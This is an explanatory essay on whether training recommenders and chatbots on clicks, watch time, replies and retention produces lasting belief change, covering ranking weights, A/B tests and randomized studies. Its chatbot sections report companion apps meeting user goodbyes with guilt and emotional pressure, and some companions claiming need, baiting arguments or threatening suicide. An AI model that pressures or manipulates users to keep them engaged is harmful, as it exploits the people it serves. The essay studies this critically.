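# Engagement metrics and durable belief change as training targets

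## How systems are trained on what users do

Engagement metrics count what people do on a digital service, such as the posts they click, the seconds they watch, the replies they write and the days they return. Companies that run social feeds and video sites train their recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees next, to raise these counts. Companies can also train chatbots on them. Durable belief change is a change in people's beliefs, caused by a message or a system, that researchers can still measure after a stated interval, such as a month. A system could in principle increase either one without affecting the other, so it matters which of them training on engagement produces.

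An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these figures represent the attention they sell to advertisers. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), a report by a working group of recommender experts, says that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage.

### From a log of actions to a ranked feed

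A feed has to put the available items in some order, and 100 items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways, according to written testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021). That is too many to compare, so platforms score each item separately and then sort by score.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, written by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the usual steps. A fast, rough filter first cuts the whole stock of posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, based on what similar users did with similar posts. Engineers at several firms call the predicted probability of a like "p-like". The model learns from a log in which every row pairs a user and a post, with a 1 or a 0 for each action, such as a like or a reply,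 to show whether the user took it. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit those ones and zeros as closely as possible. For one action with predicted probability p and outcome y, the standard penalty is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the model gave a low probability to something that then happened.

Predictions about any one person are weak. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Predictions are much better in the aggregate, which is the level at which a ranker works. The log also depends on what the previous ranker put at the top. On a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that the rate of likes and reposts depends strongly on how high a post appeared. A model that ignored position would overestimate the appeal of posts that had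 been shown near the top.

The next step turns several probabilities into one score. X (2026) documents it for its "For You" feed, where a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) predicts fifteen actions for each post. They include likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent on the post, and also blocks, mutes and reports. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

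Score = Σ (weight of action i × predicted probability of action i)

It then adjusts the scores, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, and sorts the posts by score. In August 2026, Social Media Today relayed a Business Insider reporter's reading of the weights in X's published code: about 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report. The table applies these four weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

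| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 | 1% | 0.0050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 1.2% | 0.0600 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 | 0.02% | 0.0040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| Score | | | 0.0377 | | 0.0456 |

Post B ranks first despite having a quarter of the likes and ten times the expected reports, because a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If its chance of being reported doubled, its score would fall to about 0.022 and it would rank second. The score does not measure what a reader believes after reading either post.

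Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people set the weights, and in doing so they make most of the judgements about what the feed is for. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, used the same weighted sum and then adjusted the result for how close the user was to the person posting. Narayanan reads that adjustment as a deliberate push against short-term engagement in the hope of long-term satisfaction, which the system could not measure. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the problem more formally, setting each weight according to how faithfully the action reflects the value a user gets from an item and how noisy the prediction of that action is. An action that closely tracks value can still deserve a modest weight if the model predicts it badly.

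The weights and models also change often. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced a ranking model for X that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a candidate-stage model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X has not disclosed how much weight it gives these signals relative to likes and replies.

### How an A/B test decides which ranker stays

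Nobody can tell from the formula what effect such a change will have. The code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily multiply their reach by the same amount, because scores affect reach only through a feedback loop between users and the ranker. Only Twitter could know the actual effect on reach, and only if it had run a test.

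In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current ranker (A) and others to a challenger (B), waits days or weeks, and compares the averages of the metrics it cares about. These might include minutes per day or retention, the share of users who come back on or by a given later day. If B raises the chosen metric by more than chance would explain, without visibly harming the others the team tracks, the company gives B to everyone, and the next challenger has to beat it.

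Over many rounds, these tests act as a second layer of training. The first layer fits the prediction model to the log of user behavior. In the second, the team keeps any change that raised the metric, whatever the reason. If a ranker raised retention by shifting people's opinions towards those of the accounts they follow, it would pass the test just like one that raised retention by loading faster, and the team would have no reason to notice the difference.

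Short tests can miss effects that take time to appear. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep holdout groups, users who don't receive design changes, for twelve months or more. Even a long holdout reveals effects only on the outcomes the platform measures.

### Training a chatbot on the same signals

A chatbot writes its replies instead of picking them from a stock, so its developer needs some way to turn user signals into better writing. Some of those signals are engagement in the sense above: the user sends another message, stays for an hour, returns the next day. Others are explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a reply, and these are approval signals. The difference matters because a person can approve of an answer and leave at once, or keep talking to a system that annoys them. (A like on a social feed looks similar to a thumbs-up, but platforms log it and weight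 it along with clicks and shares, and it counts as engagement here.)

Developers usually begin by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict the signal from a conversation and a reply. If the signal is yes-or-no, such as whether the user wrote back, the reward r is the predicted probability, and the training is the same as for "p-like". If the data consist of choices between two replies, developers usually model the probability that reply a is chosen over reply b as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) and fit r to the recorded choices. In both cases, the reward model can score any reply, including replies that no user has seen.

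The simplest use of that score is best-of-several selection. The chatbot drafts several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This can change the chatbot's visible behaviour a lot without changing its parameters. Suppose a third of its drafts end with a question, and the reward model always scores those higher because questions draw answers. With four drafts per message, about 80% of the replies users see will end with a question.

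Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. Training scores the model's replies and updates the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers commonly maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. They must also choose a horizon, which is how far into the future the objective counts rewards. A horizon of one message counts only the user's next reaction, while a horizon of weeks means training can favour a reply that raises the metric days later.

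### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All of these methods train a system to raise a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome someone wants. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to lose its connection with the outcome once people make it a target. For example, before a ranker is optimized for replies, the posts with many replies may well be the ones that friends enjoy discussing. Afterwards, the ranker will also promote every other kind of post that gets replies.

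Something similar happened with Facebook's 2018 score, which the company meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. According to Narayanan, Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that posts which provoked outrage were gaining reach. Mark Zuckerberg had already written in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues dispute that, since the ranker gives creators a reason to make such posts. Their objection is a good one, and it implies a worse problem, because changing the ranking also changes what creators post.

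These cases compare engagement with user satisfaction or with the quality of the content that circulates. Platforms adopted engagement as a proxy for user value and advertising revenue, and whether it is also a proxy for belief change is a separate question. A metric might track belief change well even if it is a bad proxy for what users value, or it might be bad for both.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

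A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a new tram line will cut traffic. An attitude is a liking or disliking, such as being for or against the tram. Behaviour is what a person does, such as riding the tram or voting for the mayor who built it. The three don't always match, so someone may accept every claim about the tram and still resent it.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes the first distinction in similar terms, between states that describe the world and states that aim to bring something about in it. It calls the likes and dislikes "preferences". Much of the research on recommenders uses that word loosely, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) acknowledges that it sometimes covers beliefs as well. A finding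 that a feed changed its users' "preferences" may therefore mean only that they now click on different things.

Engagement is attractive as evidence partly because clicks are behaviour, and recommenders infer what people like from what they do. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely dropped systems that ask people for ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. They add that behaviour also shapes preferences, since people often do something first and come to like it afterwards. So when engagement rises after a round of training, the log is consistent with at least three explanations. The system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to act in ways that its objective rewards. Ashton and Franklin point out that these are hard to tell apart.

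A randomized comparison can estimate how much a message, feed or chatbot changes people's opinions. Researchers randomly assign people either to see or use it or to see something irrelevant, and later ask both groups the same question. The estimated effect is the average answer in the first group minus the average in the second. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including their earlier opinions and the news they read in the meantime. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed group can't separate the effect of the exposure from the effect of other events. Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't is even worse, because those who clicked may have already agreed.

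The design is the same as in an A/B test, but it measures a different outcome. One experiment can record both outcomes. In a study of X's feed that Nature Asia (2026) summarized, researchers assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and looked at their engagement and their policy priorities.

### Why the question arises

Engagement is far cheaper to measure than durable belief change. Platforms record engagement within seconds, for every user. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves over half a million records. Measuring durable belief change requires a survey, a control group, and a second survey later to check whether any change lasted.

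Small changes in belief are much harder to measure than small changes in logged behavior. For a yes-or-no belief that about half of people hold, a study with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the difference, which is larger than most plausible effects of a single message. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, a simple comparison needs roughly 39,000 people per group. If half of the recruits ignore the follow-up, the study has to recruit twice as many. Asking about the belief beforehand reduces these numbers. A platform that tests a ranker on a million users per group gets a margin of at most 0.14 points on any yes-or-no action it logs, without paying for interviews.

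Anyone training a persuasive system would want engagement to be a good enough training signal. Persuasion here means a change of belief or behaviour in a direction that the sender or the system aims at. One claim is that a system can learn to persuade from engagement data. A message has to get someone's attention before it can change their mind, and replies and shares show that it got some response. People may also return to sources they have started to believe. On this view, billions of logged reactions contain a lot of information about what influences people, and a system that optimizes for engagement would learn to persuade even if nobody intended it to.

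The rival claim is that training on engagement teaches a system only to capture attention, which means getting and holding people's time whether or not their beliefs change. People click on what they already agree with and on what disgusts them. They can also read a sound argument, change their minds and close the page without clicking or replying, which would count as a failure in an engagement log. An engagement score also doesn't reward moving opinion in any particular direction, so a system could become extremely good at raising it without changing what people believe.

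The two claims predict different results in a randomized comparison. If the first is right, people assigned to the system trained more heavily on engagement should end up with different beliefs from the control group, and the gap should grow as the training gets better at increasing engagement. If the second is right, time spent should rise while the difference in belief stays close to zero.

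## What clicks, watch time, replies and retention record

Most engagement objectives combine clicks, watch time, replies and retention. A server can log the events behind each metric without asking the user anything, and each metric can rise for reasons unrelated to belief. The companies that rank by these metrics discovered some of those reasons themselves, usually after a metric had risen and users had become unhappy. They then changed the metric, and in several cases explained why.

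### Clicks

A click is a tap or press on an item the service displays. Items shown more often collect more clicks, so companies usually use the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared. Video sites also count views, which are little more than clicks that started a video.

People click on an article or video before they have seen it. They react to the title and picture, and perhaps to the name of whoever posted it, so making these more inviting raises the click rate even if the item itself is dull. A click therefore can't show that the item persuaded anyone. Click counts also leave out people who believe a headline and scroll on.

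Repeated clicks can be a sign that the system is failing. YouTube gave an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post about the history of its rankings. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that appears to have them, but finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. They click on the next recommendation and find another fan talking. Each wrong video adds one click, the same as the right video does when they finally find it.

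YouTube designed its suggestions to drive views until March 2012, when it began to favour videos that people kept watching over those they clicked on and abandoned. Later that year it announced the same change for its search results. YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that ranking by views had rewarded videos for attracting clicks whether or not they kept anyone watching, and it gave cleavage in thumbnails as an example. It also had a commercial reason to want more viewing, which meant more revenue for the people who made the videos. People watched over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day. YouTube also took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier, but this part of its argument turned out to be weak.

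Views fell by 20% as soon as the change took effect, while the time people spent watching went up. This suggests that many of the old clicks had led to videos people soon closed.

Disapproval can also raise clicks. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes a Facebook memo from November 2018 whose author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when the comments were more negative. The author checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Some people who clicked may already have been inclined to agree with the commenters and wanted to see what they were angry about.

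### Watch time

Watch time is the number of seconds a video plays on a user's device. Companies total it by video, day or session (one continuous stretch of use). The equivalent for posts with text and pictures is dwell time, the number of seconds a post stays on the screen.

Watch time is a better record than a click of whether someone had a chance to take in a message, since a person who closes a video after five seconds can't have followed its argument. But it is weak evidence of what viewers believe. A believer might watch a flat-earth video because they agree with it, a physics teacher because it is funny, and an undecided viewer because it is persuading them, and the log would show the same twenty minutes for each. Much of what people watch contains no claims. Autoplay also adds watch time after people have left the room.

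YouTube's 2012 watch-time objective optimized for how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session, including the videos people watched afterwards. YouTube told video makers that shortening their videos so that viewers finished more of each one would not help, and that padding them wouldn't necessarily help either.

Within a few years YouTube's engineers doubted whether this was enough. Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations, said in a story published by Arab News that he had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, thought it very good, and realized that nothing in the company's data showed how much he had liked it. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings watching sports highlights and makeup tutorials. In January 2017 YouTube started using a survey that reached nearly 10% of its users to predict which videos people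 would rank among the best they had recently watched. It also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people pressed them for different reasons.

By 2021 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only the videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so it trained a model to predict everyone's ratings and checks the predictions against answers it held back from training.

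Star ratings measure approval, so the surveys moved YouTube partly from engagement towards approval. Viewing time was still YouTube's chief goal when it introduced them. A YouTube guide lists "appeal" (clicks), "engagement" (viewing duration) and "satisfaction" (likes and surveys) side by side, and Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time still mattered alongside survey answers. The Mozilla Foundation, which has campaigned for changes to YouTube's recommendations, argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

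Even accurate satisfaction ratings don't measure whether a viewer's beliefs changed. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, conceded in 2017 that people report satisfaction with many things, including videos that call the moon landing a hoax. A viewer who gives such a video five stars may have believed the claim for years, may have just come to believe it, or may simply enjoy conspiracy theories. The rating pushes the video to more people in all three cases, though only the second involves a change of belief.

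The corrections did not always reduce viewing time. YouTube says that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. It is plausible that people put off by such videos stop watching only gradually, in which case a two-week test could have favoured leaving the videos' ranking alone.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

People often watch things they would rather not have watched. In a Mozilla Foundation study of how YouTube responds to user feedback, participants described "guilty pleasures", clickbait, and videos they had opened by accident. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this can happen even when users know what is good for them.

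In one model of user behavior, the user has inconsistent preferences. System 1, the impulsive part of the mind, drives the user toward the next item without regard for the future. System 2, the reflective part, weighs the value of the items against other uses of the time. The user continues as long as System 1 favors continuing, and System 2 decides only when that impulse lapses.

A simplified version needs four numbers. Each worthwhile item gives System 2 a value v, and every item, worthwhile or not, costs W, the value of the time it takes. After each worthwhile item, there is a probability q that the feed still has another one to offer. If it doesn't, the user has had enough, and everything from then on is worth nothing to them. They would now like to leave, but at each step there is a probability p that impulse carries them on to one more item. This gives the following averages:

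Items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The left-hand term of the first formula counts worthwhile items, and the right-hand term counts worthless ones. The table compares an invented feed with two possible changes to it, using v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Worthwhile items | Worthless items | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
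| Original | 3/4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| More good material | 6/7 | 1/2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 13 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight, so both would get the same passing result in an A/B test on session length. However, one cuts the value of the session from 7 to 4, while the other raises it to 13.

If p rose to 9/10, the user would sit through nine worthless items on average, and the session would leave them worse off. They would do better never to open the app, and in the model, System 2 foresees this. A company that keeps making its feed harder to stop using can therefore gain minutes for a while and then lose users. Retention might eventually show this, but session length among the remaining users would not.

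The session gets 60% longer even though the model doesn't represent beliefs and the user's tastes never change. How often real feeds resemble the second row of the table is an empirical question that can't be determined from the model.

### Replies and reactions

A reply is a written response to another user's post. Platforms usually count replies together with reshares and reactions, which are one-tap emoji such as "love" or "angry". These actions take more effort than watching, so they show that a post provoked someone to act, but not whether that person agreed with it.

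Facebook's formula had no way to subtract comments from people who hated a post, and BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to the company about this in 2018. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe how Facebook changed its ranking at the start of 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was a feed that was more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being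 than interacting with others, and said he expected time on the site to fall. The company also had a less publicized motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

According to Metz, the formula for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, 15 for replying to an event invitation, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. (Hagey and Horwitz put some replies to invitations at 30.) A comment needed about five words to count as significant. The adjustment for closeness then multiplied the points, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger, even an angry one, could therefore earn 9 points, more than a "love" reaction from a close friend.

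Facebook gave itself little more than a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments that gave some people's posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts those people would go on to write. So Facebook valued comments partly because they keep people posting. That was a reasonable goal when original posts were declining, but a belief-change measure would have to track the effect on a post's readers rather than its author.

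By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests from August 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, but according to an internal note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the feed rose. The two accounts may use different measures. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, even as the count that Facebook had chosen because it seemed more meaningful than watch time was improving.

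Political parties said the formula also changed what they posted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards ones that did better on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reasons to blame an algorithm for its tone. None of the research that Hagey and Horwitz or Metz describe tested whether the messages also changed the people who received them. One employee commented that their mother had become polarized, but that is a single impression with nothing to compare it to.

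Facebook's later fixes targeted particular signals. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that Facebook began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes in 2017. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in 2020 it decided to cut it to zero. Metz quotes the proposal for that last change, whose writers had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In spring 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting civic and health posts based on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, after early tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. When its integrity team proposed extending the change to other posts, Zuckerberg said he would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions.

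Twitter, now X, has also given replies far more weight than likes. *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes the first weights that Twitter published in 2023. Twitter soon revised them, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values. In the latest release, on 13 August 2026, X added its working weights to the published code, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

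| Formula | Like | Reply or comment | One reply in likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first half of 2018 | 1 | 30 (if significant) | 30 |
| Twitter, first release of 2023 | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| Twitter, revised 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The weights in X's formulas multiply predicted probabilities, so the ratio may have fallen because the prediction models changed, not because the company cares less about replies. In both of the 2023 formulas, a reply that the original author then answered was worth 75 points, or 150 likes, which favours posts that start a back-and-forth of any kind. Copied links, which carry more weight than replies in the 2026 formula, are ambiguous too, since people may send someone a post because it convinced them or because they want to laugh at it together.

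### Engagement against what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested a feed ranked this way against its users' judgement. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected the tweets at the top of each user's personalized feed, along with the tweets the user would have seen at that moment in a reverse-chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Participants answered questions about individual tweets, including what emotions the tweet expressed, how it made them feel about their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers compared the answers for the two sets.

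Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The ranking selected tweets for their predicted engagement, but users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This mismatch mostly involved political tweets, since users slightly preferred the ranked set across all tweets.

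The researchers also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also reduced the share of tweets from the other political side, which the researchers thought could lead to echo chambers. People may prefer a feed partly because it contains less that could change their minds, so following stated preferences more closely could make a feed less likely to persuade them.

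The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* summarizes an earlier version of the study as showing that these political tweets reinforced negative beliefs about opposing groups. The study's design does not support that conclusion, because participants reported how a tweet made them feel while they were looking at it, and nobody checked a week later whether their opinions of others had worsened. A claim about belief needs a randomized comparison like the X experiment that Nature Asia summarized.

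Stanford HAI's more recent *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* finds a similar mismatch with broader values. It compares the content of X's feed with the personal values that users say they hold, and reports that the feed drifts further from those values as the system gets better at reading behaviour. More accurate prediction of engagement would not be expected to close the gap, because the prediction is not aimed at values.

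### Replies to a chatbot

In a chatbot conversation, a reply is the user's next message. Companies can record the number of messages per conversation, the conversation's length, or whether the user replied at all, and the company behind the companion app Chai has trained reward models on such records. The message count rises when a useful answer leads to further questions, but also when the user has to correct a wrong answer or ask again after a vague one.

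The clearest case is how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on widely downloaded companion apps. In roughly two-fifths of them, the chatbot answered the goodbye with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting at something interesting they would miss.

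They then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with a bot, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative ones. The manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. The researchers also measured several feelings and found that curiosity and anger at the chatbot's pressure could statistically account for the extra messages, but enjoyment could not. This evidence is weaker than the experimental result because the researchers randomized the farewells, not the feelings. The message count rises by the same amount whether a user writes back out of curiosity or to say angrily that they are leaving.

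In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Training on replies would reward these farewells, but training on long-run retention might penalize them, so the two metrics can conflict regardless of any effect on belief.

Those experiments used brief conversations with an unfamiliar bot. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied established relationships by interviewing 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat logs. The companions coaxed them into staying, claimed to need their care, and sometimes baited them into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study can't show how common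 such behaviour is, but it does show that it occurs in commercial products. It also can't show that the companies trained for it, because a model could pick up clinginess from fiction about needy lovers without any engagement signal.

### Retention

Companies commonly measure retention after seven or thirty days. Notifications, habit, a lack of alternatives and the product's usefulness all raise it. Of the four metrics, retention covers the longest period and is the hardest to raise with tricks that users resent.

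Retention can be high without any change in belief, though it may look like the best metric for tracking belief. A good weather app has excellent retention without changing anyone's views, and a newspaper can keep its readers for decades by agreeing with them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what makes people want to come back to a chatbot, and what else changes at the same time. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and behaved as if it were building a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to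 the versions, and each person had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Yet at the end of the month, those who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Each week, they had also felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern known from addiction research, but they stress that the parallel is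 loose. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less.

The researchers detected no benefit to people from any of this. The difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups was 0.00 standard deviations, and the difference in social health was too small to distinguish from zero.

The 5.83 points measure stated intention, not retention. Participants came back every weekday because the study asked them to, so the experiment can't show how many would have returned on their own. People are often wrong about what they will do, but if intentions predict returns even roughly, a company that selected for retention would favour warmth that its users were tiring of and that did them no measurable good.

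One belief did change. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking versions scored 4.93 points higher on the belief that AI systems really are conscious, with feelings and self-awareness. Among those who had a single conversation, the researchers detected no difference a month later. This randomized comparison shows that a chatbot that makes people want to return can also change what they think is true. Whether the change lasts is unknown, because the researchers asked at the end of the four weeks, not later.

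The two outcomes responded differently to warmth, though. The intention to seek companionship peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and was lower with the warmest one, while belief in AI consciousness trended steadily upward with warmth. A company that tuned the chatbot for demand would therefore choose the moderate setting, while a company that wanted people to believe in AI consciousness might make it warmer.

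*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for an ordinary assistant. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people had a five-minute conversation with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for talking to an AI about personal issues rose by 11.6% and the preference for talking to a human fell by 10.3%. Those assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the shift to a change of belief: people discover that AI is better at emotional support than they had expected. That is a reasonable reading, but the figures measure preferences, and someone could come to prefer AI out of convenience without revising any belief about what it can do.

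### Ranking by accuracy and by changed minds

YouTube eventually made accuracy a factor in its ranking. Outside evaluators use published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or harmful, and certified experts judge medical claims. YouTube trains a model on these judgements and uses it to score videos across the site. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It says Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The evaluators look only at the video, so its score doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. A flat-earth video gets the same low score whether it converts thousands of people or none.

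To rank by belief change, YouTube would have to run a randomized comparison for each video and promote or demote the video according to the difference in what people later believed. Neither YouTube's posts nor the accounts of Facebook's internal research by Metz and by Hagey and Horwitz describe anything like this. The fifteen actions in X's published score are all things people do on the site.

Advertising comes closer to using durable belief change as a target. Google sells "brand lift" studies, which survey people who saw a video ad and a control group who did not, and ask questions such as whether they would consider buying the brand. In 2018 it announced a bidding option, Maximize Lift, meant to show ads to the people whose opinion of a brand they were most likely to improve. The advertiser chooses the aim and pays for the measurement. The surveys reach people soon after they see the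 ad, so they don't show how long any improvement lasts.

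## What counts as a durable change of belief

Durable belief change is the gap that a randomized comparison finds between its two groups at a stated later date:

D(t) = (average belief at time t among people exposed) − (average belief at time t among comparable people not exposed)

Belief here is a person's numerical answer to a fixed question, such as how sure they are, from 0 to 100, that a new tram line will cut traffic. If the question is yes-or-no, the average is the share of people who say yes. The time since the exposure is t, and the choice of t matters because an effect can last a week and be gone within a month.

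The second average estimates what the exposed people would have believed at time t if they had never seen the message, which nobody can observe. Random assignment makes this a fair estimate, as long as the researchers keep everyone in the group they started in. If they drop the people who switched off a pro-tram film after a minute, the rest of the film group will be keener on trams than the control group, even if the film had no effect.

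Suppose half the people in a study see the film and the other half see one about gardening. The figures in the table are invented.

| Average belief that the tram will cut traffic | Before | One day later | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the tram film | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| Saw the gardening film | 50 | 51 | 57 |
| Difference, D(t) | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The tram film's effect fell by more than half between a day and a month after viewing, even though viewers became more convinced over that time. Other news about the tram had changed everyone's beliefs, including those of people who had never seen the film. A survey of viewers alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the film's effect was growing. A film can also have an effect without changing its viewers' beliefs. If the control group's belief had dropped to 45 while the viewers stayed at 50, the film would have had an effect of five points.

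An average can also hide changes that cancel out. A film that moved half its viewers up ten points and the other half down ten would have a D(t) of zero.

An engagement metric is a level. If people watched the tram film for an average of eleven minutes, that figure is complete as it stands. A control group would add nothing, because people who never got the film watched it for zero minutes. Beliefs are different because people have them already, and go on revising them, with or without the message. (A/B tests do use a control group, but the rows in the log that a ranker learns from are levels.)

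### Five things that look like belief change

People often say they agree when they don't. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment in which one real participant judges the length of lines after five actors have given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when they were paid for correct answers. When the actors gave opinions on political statements instead, participants conformed 38% of the time. A man might likewise ask a chatbot for a recipe, get an argument for the tram as well, and reply "good point" just to get back to the recipe. His reply counts as engagement, but if he gives the same answer in an anonymous survey a month later that he would have given without the argument, D(t) is zero.

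Agreement under pressure sometimes becomes a real change of belief, and asking people later and in private shows whether it has. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people's political attitudes stayed changed after they met a group that unanimously disagreed with them.

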